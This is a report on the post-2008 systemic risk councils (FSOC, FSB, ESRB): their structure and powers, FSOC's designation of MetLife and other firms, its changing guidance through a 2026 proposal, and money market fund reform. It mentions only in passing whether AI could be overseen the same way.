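# Systemic risk councils created after 2008, their record, and whether AI could use the same model

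## The three councils and what each may do

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up systemic risk councils, which bring existing financial regulators together to look for risks that no single regulator covers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) does this in the United States, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) does it in the European Union. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers the G20 group of the world's largest economies and a few other financial centres. All three gather information, publish reports and try to get bodies with legal power to act, but they don't inspect or fine banks themselves. FSOC and the FSB can also put a company or a bank on a list that subjects it to stricter rules. Some researchers and officials now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence needs a similar council, and the record of these three is the obvious evidence to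 consult.

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one firm, market or technology spreads until the whole system stops working. Two episodes from the crisis show why ordinary regulators missed it.

### Two gaps from before 2008

American International Group (AIG) was one of the largest insurers in the world, and state insurance commissioners supervised its American insurance companies. A separate unit, AIG Financial Products, had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The seller collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if the bond defaults. Many of the buyers were large banks, and many of the bonds were backed by American home loans. The state commissioners had no authority over this unit. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision did, but it mainly supervised savings banks and oversaw AIG only because AIG owned one. When the bonds lost value, the swap buyers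 demanded cash as security. AIG could not raise enough, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it money because its failure threatened the banks that relied on the swaps. The US Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) counts AIG among the nonbank firms whose distress deepened the crisis and which had no federal supervision comparable to that of banks.

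Money market funds, by contrast, clearly fell within a regulator's remit. These funds buy short-term debt from companies, banks and governments and let investors withdraw their money at any time, normally at exactly one dollar a share. Households and corporate treasurers treated them much like bank accounts, though they had no deposit insurance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised them as investment products, checking the quality of their holdings and the accuracy of their disclosures. Its job was to protect investors, so it had no particular reason to plan for a run that spread from fund to fund and made it harder for companies to borrow. That happened in September 2008, when one large fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, took losses on the debt of the bankrupt investment bank Lehman Brothers and its shares fell below a dollar. Investors then pulled money out of other funds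 as well, and companies that borrowed from the funds to cover their daily bills struggled to do so. The Treasury had to guarantee the funds to stop the run.

Regulators distinguish microprudential supervision, which concerns the safety of single firms, from macroprudential supervision, which concerns the safety of the system as a whole. The two can conflict. A bank that sells risky assets when prices fall makes itself safer. But if every bank does this in the same week, prices fall further and all of them end up weaker, even those whose supervisors approved the sale, and examining one bank's books would not reveal the problem.

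Oversight of the whole system and supervision of single firms also depend on each other. In February 2009, an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published the report that prompted the creation of the ESRB. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) repeats the group's argument that oversight of the whole system means little unless it affects how supervisors treat single firms, and that those supervisors cannot keep the system stable if they ignore risks beyond each firm. If that is right, a council has to influence the people who hold power over firms, not just watch the system. The three founding texts provide for this in quite different ways.

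### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created FSOC in Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. It made FSOC a committee of existing agencies, an idea that officially came from the Treasury, rather than the single new systemic risk regulator that some observers had wanted.

Under the U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, the council has ten voting members with one vote each. The Treasury Secretary takes the chair. Eight seats belong to the heads of federal financial agencies:

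- the Federal Reserve, the central bank
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation
- the National Credit Union Administration
- the SEC
- the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which covers derivatives
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The President appoints the tenth member, an independent insurance expert, for six years with the Senate's consent. Insurance has its own seat because the states regulate it and there is no federal insurance regulator. Five more members advise without a vote: three state regulators, the director of the Federal Insurance Office, and the director of the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that Dodd-Frank set up to support the council with data and research.

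Routine decisions need a majority of the voting members then serving. Most of the important ones need a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, which gives the Secretary what the Congressional Research Service calls an effective veto. The Secretary also sets the agenda in practice, so the council's priorities change with the administration. Its work on climate risk has stopped and started under the last three Secretaries. Each agency head casts the agency's vote alone, even when a bipartisan commission runs the agency and would have to approve any new rule. SEC commissioners reportedly complained in 2014 that they could not get into the meetings.

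FSOC is small, with 36 full-time staff and about $11 million in fiscal 2024, compared with 162 staff and $119 million at the Office of Financial Research. On 29 September 2026 the council approved spending of $9,337,069 for fiscal 2027, which covers both its own office and that of its insurance member, according to the Treasury's statement *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026). A levy on bank holding companies with more than $250 billion in assets pays for both the council and the research office, so neither depends on yearly spending votes in Congress. Even so, both shrank under Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and grew again under Janet Yellen, and by November 2025 the research office had gone three years without a permanent director.

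Though FSOC's office is small, the statute requires it to identify risks from large banks and other financial companies, as well as risks that could arise "outside the financial services marketplace". Its powers are narrower. It can designate a nonbank financial company, which puts it under Federal Reserve supervision, and it can designate payment, clearing and settlement systems, which then face tougher risk-management standards. Eight such systems have been designated continuously since 2012. For nearly everything else, FSOC can only recommend action to an agency that already has the authority, or to Congress if no agency does. In fifteen years, it used its formal procedure for making recommendations to agencies only once, on money market funds in 2012. Congress has acted on none of the few recommendations it has received from FSOC.

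Dodd-Frank also makes some drastic measures depend on FSOC. If the council finds that a large bank poses a grave threat to financial stability, the Federal Reserve may cap its leverage at 15 to 1, stop it from merging, restrict its products or, as a last resort, make it sell assets. Two thirds of the council can also overturn a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule. Nobody has ever used these powers, so it is unclear how they would work under pressure.

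### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB has a much wider reach than FSOC but almost no legal backing. The G20 leaders founded it at their London summit on 2 April 2009 to succeed the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had started in 1999. Its restated Charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) gives it tasks ranging from assessing weak points in the global financial system to coordinating the international bodies that write financial standards. Members commit to implementing international standards and undergoing peer review, but under Article 23 the Charter creates no legal rights or obligations.

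The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has 70 member institutions, according to its *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026). They are the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of 25 jurisdictions, plus ten international bodies such as the IMF and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the global rules on bank capital. Larger economies get more seats, so the United States has three and Hong Kong has one. Seat numbers matter less than they would if members voted, because the Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body, always works by consensus. In principle one member can hold up a decision, and a text that every member accepts will tend to require little of the most reluctant. Russia still has seats, though its authorities have agreed not to attend.

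Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, was chair of the FSB as of March 2026. The post is unpaid and runs for three years, renewable once. The FSB's secretariat in Basel averaged 38 people in the year to March 2026 and cost 15.2 million Swiss francs. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by the world's central banks, paid 14.9 million of that and provides the offices for free. The FSB has no assets or revenue, and its funding agreement runs until January 2028.

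The Financial Stability Board relies on peer pressure, which it applies fairly systematically. It published reviews of Spain and the Netherlands in November 2025. Every year it also publishes a colour-coded table showing how far each member jurisdiction has got with the main post-crisis reforms. In the January 2026 table, printed in the Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), all members have adopted the 2013 rules on bank capital, but the Basel Committee grades six of them "materially non-compliant" for the way they did it. The Charter attaches no penalty to such a grade, though it may embarrass a finance minister, and some investors may take note.

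The FSB can also write standards itself where no specialist body covers the subject or where an issue cuts across several sectors. It publishes an annual list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which face extra requirements. Each country still has to turn the standards and these requirements into its own rules.

### The European Systemic Risk Board

According to the preamble to the 2010 Regulation, various authorities at different levels in the EU studied system-wide risk, but no mechanism ensured that anyone issued a clear warning or followed it up. The ESRB was created to fix this. It covers the EU's whole financial system, is based in Frankfurt and has no legal personality of its own.

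Central banks dominate the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) by design. Its General Board takes the decisions. The voting members are the President and Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), the governors of the 27 national central banks, one representative of the European Commission, the heads of the three EU supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) and four people from the ESRB's advisory committees. Central bankers can hold at least 29 of these 37 votes. The lawmakers' stated reason was that central banks had expertise and existing duties in financial stability. National supervisors attend without a vote. In 2019 the European Union loosened central banks' hold slightly by amending the ESRB Regulation, so that a country whose central bank does not lead on financial stability may send somebody from the authority that does.

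The ECB President, currently Christine Lagarde, chairs the board. The original regulation gave the President this role for only the first five years, and a 2019 amendment made it permanent. The amendment also bars anyone who holds a post in a member state's central government from membership. A member state's finance minister therefore cannot sit on the board, whereas the US Treasury Secretary chairs the American council and holds a veto. Whether the bar helps is debatable, because it keeps elected politicians from steering the board's warnings but also excludes the people who could get a new law through a parliament.

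The ESRB makes most decisions by a simple majority of the members present, and the chair breaks ties. It needs two thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or make a warning public, so it can warn a government more easily in private.

The ESRB relies on the ECB for staff and money. In a companion law, the Council of the European Union (2010), which represents the member governments, required the ECB to provide the secretariat with enough people and funds, and put the staff on ECB terms of employment. By its own count, the ESRB has since collected around 90 tasks from EU laws other than its founding Regulation, and it has asked for amendments to simplify the load (European Systemic Risk Board, 2025).

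The ESRB also has less direct access to information than FSOC, which can have the Office of Financial Research collect data from companies. The ESRB normally receives figures in a summary form that does not identify individual institutions. To see more, it must give reasons and consult the relevant EU supervisory authority, which can send the request back once for further justification before the data must be provided.

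The main tools of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) are warnings and recommendations, according to its *ESRB Annual Report 2025*. A warning identifies a significant systemic risk without prescribing a specific measure. In a recommendation, the ESRB asks for stated measures by a deadline, and the recipients must act or explain why they have not. The ESRB addresses both to public authorities and cannot address a bank or an insurer directly.

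### The tools, and who has to act

| Tool | FSOC | FSB | ESRB | Who must act before anything changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Quarterly monitor and annual report; data from the Office of Financial Research | Assessments of weak points in the global system | Risk dashboard and risk assessments | Any authority with power over the risk; monitoring alone obliges nobody |
| Designation | Nonbank financial companies; payment, clearing and settlement systems | Annual list of global banks | None | The Federal Reserve for US companies; the Federal Reserve, SEC or CFTC for US payment and clearing systems; national regulators for global banks |
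| Recommendation | To a primary regulator, or to Congress | To member jurisdictions | To EU bodies, member states and national authorities, with a deadline | The recipient, who may decline; under the ESRB's rules it must give reasons |
| Warning | No separate instrument; the annual report lists emerging threats | Early Warning Exercises with the IMF | Formal warning, public or confidential | The government or authority that receives it |
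| Standards | Advice to the Federal Reserve on stricter rules for large banks and designated companies | Own standards where no specialist body covers the field; coordination of the rest | None | The Federal Reserve in the US; national lawmakers and regulators elsewhere |
| Peer review | None | Reviews of single countries and of themes across countries | No country reviews; teams of experts from member institutions check responses to recommendations | The country or authority under review |

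None of the councils appears in the last column. FSOC comes closest to an exception because designating a company changes that company's legal position by itself, but the Federal Reserve still has to write and enforce the stricter rules.

So much depends on whether the councils' members are willing to use their powers, and most of them head the agencies whose mandates left the gaps. Seven of FSOC's ten voting seats belong to institutions that existed well before the crisis, including the SEC, which oversaw money market funds. The Office of Thrift Supervision has no seat because Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act. On the ESRB, a central bank governor may vote on a recommendation addressed to that governor's own institution, and in the FSB, the countries under review help run the body that reviews them.

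There is a reasonable case for seating supervisors on these councils. They have the confidential data, and the EU's lawmakers considered their presence essential if the board was to work from complete and accurate information. They also have the legal powers, so a council that can persuade its own members to act needs no further powers. A panel of outsiders might well be franker, but it would know less and would still have to ask the same agencies to act.

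The drawback is that members have to criticize themselves or colleagues they will meet again next quarter, and FSOC's record suggests they seldom do. Dodd-Frank lets FSOC's member agencies formally refer disputes over who regulates what to the council for a recommendation, but no agency has done so in fifteen years. The council's annual reports include advice to the agencies, but the Congressional Research Service found that it is mostly to keep monitoring a problem or to continue what they are already doing. Each year, every voting member must also either declare that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps against systemic risk, or state in writing what more they should do. An agency head who chooses the second option may have to admit to Congress in writing that the agency has left something undone.

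## MetLife and the power to designate a single company

FSOC has designated four nonbank companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. It designated them between July 2013 and December 2014. By the end of October 2018 none was still designated, because MetLife had won in court and the council had released the other three. The EU's AI Act now applies designation to AI models, and some proposals would apply it to AI developers, so the American failure has some relevance to AI.

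### What section 113 requires

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act covers only nonbank financial companies. Judge Rosemary Collyer explains in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) that a company qualifies only if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or its assets. The section excludes bank holding companies, since the largest of them automatically face stricter rules. It would also exclude a cloud computing company that every bank relied on, however much damage an outage might do.

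The council can designate a company if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States, or if the company's size, mix of activities or ties to other firms could pose the same threat even without distress. Congress listed ten factors for the council to weigh, including the company's debt, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other regulators already watch it. The list does not include the cost of designation to the company. The council may also weigh any other "risk-related" factor it thinks appropriate.

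Congress did not define a threat to financial stability, so the council did, in guidance it issued in April 2012. It meant a breakdown in lending or in financial markets severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The council described three ways in which one company's troubles could cause this:

- **Exposure:** other firms have lent to the company or traded with it, and its failure would seriously weaken them.
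- **Asset liquidation:** the company has to sell so much so quickly that prices fall and other holders of the same assets lose money.
- **Critical function:** the company provides a service that markets need and nobody else can readily supply.

The guidance also sorted the ten statutory factors into six categories. Interconnectedness, size and the lack of substitutes indicated how far a company's trouble would spread. Leverage, liquidity risk and the degree of existing regulation indicated how vulnerable the company was to trouble. The outcome of MetLife's lawsuit later depended largely on the second group.

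A review under the 2012 guidance had three stages:

1. The council screened a broad group of companies with six simple measures, including total assets, total debt and short-term debt as a share of total assets.
2. It studied the remaining companies more closely, using public information and data from their regulators. When MetLife came under review, companies did not know they were in either of the first two stages.
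3. It notified the companies it had selected and collected information from them directly.

After the third stage, the council could propose a designation. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The company may ask for a hearing, and the council then votes again under the same rule. In an emergency, the council can skip the hearing. A designated company has 30 days to sue, in its home district or in Washington, and the judge may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The council must also review every designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets either standard.

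Once the council designates a company, the Federal Reserve supervises the whole company. This is a large change for an insurer, because state commissioners supervise insurance subsidiaries and may have no power over the rest of the group, as happened with AIG's swaps unit. The Federal Reserve must set rules on capital, borrowing, liquidity, risk management and concentrated exposures, and the company must write a plan for how it could be wound down in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve can also limit short-term debt or require more public disclosure. It may adapt the rules to each company, but it writes them only after the council has voted.

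### MetLife's designation and lawsuit

MetLife was the biggest life insurer in the United States. On 16 July 2013 the council told the company that it had reached the third stage. Over the next fourteen months council staff met MetLife's representatives twelve times, and the company handed over more than 21,000 pages of material. The council proposed designation on 4 September 2014 and held a hearing on 3 November. It voted 9–1 to designate MetLife on 18 December, seventeen months after notifying the company.

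The council relied only on the first ground, distress. It concluded that if MetLife got into trouble, firms exposed to it could suffer significant losses, and MetLife might have to sell assets fast enough to disrupt markets. It also found that existing regulators could not prevent either outcome. It expected winding MetLife down to be slow, because regulators and courts would have to work through a complex set of agreements between the group's companies.

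Roy Woodall, who held the council's seat for an independent insurance expert, cast the only vote against designating MetLife. Nine regulators outvoted him, though he was the only voting member whom the President had appointed for his knowledge of insurance. He had also opposed designating Prudential the year before, arguing that the council's scenarios did not fit how insurers work or how states deal with failed ones. MetLife could cite his dissent in its favor, but his expertise doesn't prove he was right. AIG had shown that people who knew insurance well could miss what an insurer was doing outside insurance.

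MetLife sued on 13 January 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page for *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. It was the only one of the four companies to sue, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in its account of the case. MetLife first argued that it did not qualify as a financial company, because more than 30 percent of its assets and more than 25 percent of its revenue were abroad. The council replied that MetLife had told the Federal Reserve in 2000 that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business. Collyer agreed with the council on this point but rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016 for two reasons.

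The court's first objection was that the council had abandoned its own guidance without admitting it. The 2012 guidance said that three of the council's six categories for assessing companies would measure how vulnerable a company was to distress. With MetLife, the council assumed the distress and considered only its consequences. It also changed the standard for what counted as a threat. Under the guidance, exposure to a company mattered if it was large enough to "materially impair" the exposed firms. The council instead found that firms exposed to MetLife could suffer significant losses, but a bank can lose a significant sum on MetLife's bonds and still carry on lending. American courts allow an agency to change its policy but expect it to acknowledge and explain the change, and the council denied that it had made one.

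The second reason was that FSOC had refused to consider the cost of designation. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost when it decided to regulate power plants, and Collyer applied the same principle to FSOC. She objected in particular that the council had counted the benefits of Federal Reserve supervision but not the costs, even though the Federal Reserve had not yet written any rules for MetLife. *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, by the law firm Dechert, summarises her reasoning that the council cannot tell whether designation does more harm than good without knowing the costs.

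The council had decent answers to both points. The first ground in the statute concerns what distress at a company *could* do, which naturally reads as assuming the distress. Few people in 2006 would have rated AIG likely to fail, so a council that waited for signs of weakness might have passed over the company Congress had in mind. As for cost, the statute's list of risk factors does not include it. The council's lawyers also argued that Congress plainly expected designation to come before the Federal Reserve's rules in some cases, which makes the cost hard to estimate when the council votes. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted", in a statement reported by JD Supra (2016).

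The weakest part of the council's case was its own 2012 guidance. If the council had never promised to assess vulnerability, or had openly dropped the promise, the first reason for the ruling would have been much harder to sustain. Collyer ruled on how the council had reached its decision, not on whether MetLife was safe, so the council could still start again with an analysis of vulnerability and cost.

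The government appealed the MetLife ruling in April 2016, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018 before the appeals court had decided it. One district judge's opinion therefore remains the only judgment on a designation. Other judges don't have to follow it, but any designated company can sue in the same court in Washington, and the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make future designations harder to defend.

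### The three companies that did not sue

GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric, is the best case for designation. The council designated it in July 2013 and released it in June 2016. In between, according to the council's figures, it disposed of $272 billion of assets, cut its use of short-term funding by 86 percent and reorganised its corporate structure. These changes relate directly to the risks that section 113 is meant to address, since a lender that depends less on short-term funding has less reason to dump assets in a panic. Lew chaired the council at both votes, so a change of administration cannot explain the release.

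It is harder to say whether designation caused the shrinkage. Steven Mnuchin, who succeeded Lew, told Congress in 2019 that designation had encouraged all the companies to reduce their risks, and that it was good news that none remained on the list. The law does create that incentive, since a company can escape designation by changing its business. But General Electric had its own reasons to retreat from finance. Its lending arm had needed government support in the 2008 crisis, and when General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of that arm, it told investors that it wanted to concentrate on industry. Designation probably strengthened a case for selling that management already found attractive. It is also unclear how much risk left the financial system, because the loans that GE Capital sold now belong to others, whose funding may or may not be safer.

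Mnuchin's claim fits the two insurers less well. The council designated AIG in July 2013 and released it in September 2017. It designated Prudential in September 2013 and released it in October 2018. Mnuchin chaired the council for both releases. Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation. In the legible parts of a heavily redacted 66-page justification for the release, the council acknowledged that Prudential's market share had been stable, that its exposures in capital markets had not changed much and that its legal structure was still complex, with hundreds of separate entities. The Congressional Research Service concluded that much of this evidence contradicted the decision, and that outsiders could not properly evaluate either release without the confidential material. Either the council was wrong to designate Prudential in 2013, or it was wrong to release it in 2018,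 or the decisive facts are in the redacted material.

The insurers' designations also ended before the stricter rules took effect. The Federal Reserve proposed standards for insurers but never finalized them, partly because it struggled to adapt rules written for banks. An insurer mostly owes money to policyholders over decades, while a bank's depositors can withdraw theirs at any time, so the same capital and liquidity requirements make little sense for both. Without final standards, the council had to defend the benefits of a regime that didn't yet exist, and there is no record of whether that regime would have made an insurer safer.

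The council has not designated a company since. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of the council starting a review of any company after 2014. For CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the inspectors general of the member agencies examined the five years to July 2024. They found that the council's designations committee had not met in that time, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council said that the committee had nothing to do because no company had been selected for designation, and that two other committees were watching for threats. The inspectors accepted this and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

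Perhaps no remaining nonbank is dangerous enough to designate, although the largest have generally grown since 2018. The council's members may also doubt that designation works. The Congressional Research Service leans towards a third explanation, that designation became politically untenable. The four designated companies could easily argue that the council had singled them out from their competitors. Three of them were insurers, which let the industry present the policy as a federal takeover of a business that Congress had left to the states. Investment banks had been central to the crisis, but the big independent ones had failed, merged or become bank holding companies. When the council looked at asset managers in 2014, the industry and the SEC reportedly persuaded it not to go further. The FSB also dropped its own list of systemically important insurers.

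### Eight market utilities that nobody fought over

FSOC's power to designate payment, clearing and settlement systems has caused almost no trouble. Title VIII of Dodd-Frank calls them financial market utilities. The council designated eight in 2012, and all eight are still designated.

Five of the eight are central counterparties. These stand between the buyer and the seller in a trade and pay one side if the other defaults, so the failure of one could hit every large firm in its market at once. They are the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, ICE Clear Credit, the National Securities Clearing Corporation and the Options Clearing Corporation. ICE Clear Credit handles credit default swaps, the product that brought down AIG. The other three are the Clearing House Payments Company, which runs a payment system for banks; CLS Bank, which settles currency trades;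 and the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities and records who owns them.

These utilities have fewer legal protections than MetLife had. They can contest a designation before the council but cannot go to court if they lose, and the law does not require the council to reconsider them regularly. They have had much less reason to object, though. Each kept its existing regulator, whether the Federal Reserve, the SEC or the CFTC, and the new risk-management standards resemble what these regulators already required. Dodd-Frank also gives the utilities access to the Federal Reserve's payment services, interest-bearing accounts and emergency lending.

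MetLife faced a new regulator, unknown rules and no comparable benefit. Designating a clearing house is also easier to justify, because its importance to the market is obvious from what it does. To designate an insurer, the council had to argue about how policyholders and bondholders might behave in a hypothetical crisis.

### From the 2012 guidance to the 2026 proposal

The statute has barely changed since 2010, but the council has rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third rewrite, each time after a change of administration.

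| | 2012 guidance | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Screening of individual companies | Risky activities across all firms | Whichever tool suits the risk | Risky activities across all firms |
| Cost-benefit test before designation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Three categories measure vulnerability | Council must assess it | No assessment required | Council must assess it |
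| Damage that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the system's ability to support the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

Mnuchin's council adopted the 2019 version, which made designation a last resort. Under its activities-based approach, the council would first look for a dangerous practice and ask the relevant regulators to deal with it wherever it occurred. If several companies were lending securities in a risky way, for example, the council would seek better rules for securities lending before it considered putting one lender under Federal Reserve supervision. The council also promised a cost-benefit analysis, as Collyer had required, and an "off-ramp", an explanation of how a designated company could get released.

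The council under Janet Yellen removed these conditions in November 2023, calling them unwarranted hurdles. It would choose between designation and rules for a whole activity depending on the risk, and would no longer have to exhaust the alternatives before designating a company. A House committee backed a resolution to overturn the change, but the new guidance stayed in force.

On 25 March 2026, the council, chaired by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach (Federal Register, 2026). *Back to the Future* (Debevoise, 2026) describes the effect as a longer and narrower path to designation. Under the proposal, the council would begin by monitoring markets for risky products and practices. If it found any, it would usually work informally with the responsible regulator. It could also write to the regulator and ask for a written reply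 by a set date saying what the regulator intended to do. This resembles the ESRB's duty to act or explain, except that the council could only request a reply.

The council would turn to a single company only if all this failed or looked inadequate. After a preliminary review, it would tell the company and its regulators what steps could remove the danger, and it would generally expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days. The company would therefore have a chance to avoid designation at a stage when MetLife had not even known it was under review. The in-depth review, the two votes and the hearing would come only after that. A designated company would get a yearly review and the chance of an oral hearing every five years.

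The cost-benefit test is the most demanding part of the proposal. The council would designate a company only if the expected gain in financial stability justified the cost to the company and the economy. But the Federal Reserve has to write its rules for the company after the vote, and the proposal acknowledges that the council will not know those rules when it weighs costs and benefits. For a company that resembles a bank, the council may use the rules for large banks as a stand-in. The proposal offers no equivalent for insurers, which have made up three quarters of all designations. The proposal is also less strict about the likelihood of distress than it first appears. The council would examine what could push a company into distress, but would not have to find that distress is reasonably likely.

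The council would also start treating obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as a possible risk to financial stability. It could then spend its time considering whether regulation is excessive, although it was set up because regulators had done too little.

The public had until 14 May 2026 to comment. Treasury staff briefed the council on the responses on 15 July, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) records that work on a final version would continue. At the same meeting, staff were still planning the 2026 annual report. The Treasury's account of the September meeting mentions neither the final version nor the report. The 2023 guidance applies until the council adopts a final text.

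Congress may settle part of the argument by passing the FSOC Improvement Act, H.R. 3682, which would require the council to consider whether any other action could reduce the risk before it designates a company. The House Financial Services Committee took up the bill in September 2025, and in March 2026 the fund industry was urging the Senate to pass it. The councils under Mnuchin and Yellen each replaced earlier guidance, but a later council could not replace a statute. A bill that passed the House during Trump's first term went further and would have abolished the power to designate companies and market utilities.

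### How high the bar should be

Supporters of a high bar worry that designation distorts competition and makes planning harder. If the council puts one of three similar lenders under the Federal Reserve, customers may move to the other two because they are cheaper, and the risk moves with them. A rule for the whole activity avoids this. It also leaves oversight to regulators who know the business, whereas the Federal Reserve did not know insurance when it began supervising insurers. The Investment Company Institute, in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), welcomed the proposal on behalf of investment funds, whose managers had been possible candidates for designation in 2014. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, in remarks carried by the news service Mondo Visione, argued that firms cannot plan when they might be designated arbitrarily. Most firms are fairly unlikely to be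 designated, since the council has designated only four in sixteen years, including MetLife.

Opponents think a high bar would in effect give up the power. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Sierra Club object that the proposal will make it harder to designate firms that endanger the system. Delay is a large part of the problem. MetLife's designation took seventeen months under the lighter 2012 guidance, and the new version would add a search for alternatives, 180 days to fix problems and an economic analysis. The council lists delay as the proposal's main drawback. It would keep its emergency powers, but could use them only if it recognised the emergency in time.

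The council can only recommend a rule for an activity, so the activities-based approach also depends on regulators adopting it. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators have adopted almost no such rules to contain systemic risk since 2019. This is the most serious objection to the proposal, because the case for making designation a last resort assumes that the alternatives tried first will work.

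But making designation easier has not revived it either. The 2023 guidance removed the hurdles that critics of the new proposal don't want restored, yet there was no public sign of a review under Yellen or Bessent in the next two years. Under any guidance, the Treasury Secretary alone can block a designation, and so can any four of the ten voting members.

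## Money market funds and the limits of pressing another regulator

In November 2012, FSOC made its one formal attempt to press another regulator, over money market funds. Five weeks later the ESRB asked the European Commission for similar reforms, and the FSB has since pressed its own members on the same subject. None of the three could write the rule, so the funds are a good test of what happens when a council finds a dangerous practice that somebody else has to stop. Whether the councils saw the risk, whether anyone followed their advice and whether the advice was good are separate questions with different answers.

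### Why a fixed price invites a run

Most investment funds pay departing investors whatever their shares are worth that day. A money market fund with a fixed price may round its share price to the nearest cent, so it pays $1.00 per share as long as the true value stays within half a cent of that.

Suppose a fund has 100 million shares and $100 million of short-term debt. One borrower gets into trouble, and the debt is now worth $99.6 million. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, but the fund rounds this up and still pays $1.00. If the holders of 40 million shares leave, they take $40 million. The other 60 million shares then have $59.6 million behind them, or 99.3 cents each, which is too little to round up to $1.00. The fund has "broken the buck", and the investors who stayed bear the whole loss. Even investors who don't believe the fund is failing have a reason to leave if they suspect that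 others might, because those who leave early get the full $1.00.

Forced sales make this worse. If the fund must accept 1 percent less than the debt is worth to raise that $40 million quickly, it loses another $0.4 million, and the remaining shares fall to about 98.7 cents. A floating price would fix the rounding problem, because the first investors out would get 99.6 cents like everyone else, but it would not fix the problem of forced sales. Managers tend to sell whatever is easiest to sell, which leaves the remaining investors with debt that is harder to sell, so investors still have some reason to leave first.

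The run of September 2008 followed this pattern. According to FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), the Reserve Primary Fund held $62 billion when its share price fell below $1, and within days investors pulled more than $300 billion from prime funds, which lend mainly to companies and banks. The Treasury then guaranteed more than $3 trillion of fund shares.

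### The SEC's deadlock and section 120

The SEC tightened its rules in 2010, requiring funds to hold safer, shorter-term debt, keep more liquid assets and run stress tests. But funds kept their fixed share price and still had nothing set aside to absorb losses. FSOC recognized the risk, which the 2008 crisis had already exposed, and called for deeper reform in its 2011 and 2012 annual reports.

In August 2012, SEC Chairman Mary Schapiro gave up on a plan to reform money market funds. *Money Market Funds FSOC Proposes Reform* (JD Supra, 2012) reports that three of the five commissioners would not support even publishing it for comment. In late September, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner wrote to fellow council members and urged them to use section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act.

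Section 120 deals with activities rather than single companies, and it works in four steps:

1. The council determines that a financial activity could create or increase the risk of serious liquidity or credit problems spreading between firms or markets.
2. It consults the primary regulator and asks the public for comments.
3. It may then issue a final recommendation for new or tougher standards, which must take account of the cost to long-term economic growth.
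4. The regulator must adopt those standards, or similar ones that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not.

If the regulator refuses, the council can only report the refusal to Congress. For four years the council also imposed an extra requirement on itself. Dinwoodie (2024), a former SEC and Treasury official, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie* that the 2019 guidance required the council to check whether the regulator would weigh costs against benefits, and to do the analysis itself if not. The 2023 guidance dropped this requirement.

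On 13 November 2012 the council voted unanimously to propose three alternatives for public comment:

- **A floating price.** Funds would lose their special permission to round.
- **A small buffer and a delay.** Funds would set aside up to 1 percent of assets against losses. Investors would also have to wait 30 days for the last 3 percent of any balance above $100,000, and that money would absorb losses first if the buffer ran out. Somebody with $10 million in a fund would have about $300,000 at stake after leaving.
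- **A larger buffer.** Funds would set aside 3 percent, or less if they also accepted other safeguards, such as spreading their lending more widely.

In the example above, either buffer would have covered the $0.4 million loss on the debt. The industry preferred to leave the funds alone in normal times and let them charge fees or restrict withdrawals under stress. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its memo *FSOC Turns Up the Heat on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), read the council's vote as a rejection of that idea. FSOC did not quite rule it out, but it asked its supporters to address the concern that such restrictions could set off runs across the industry.

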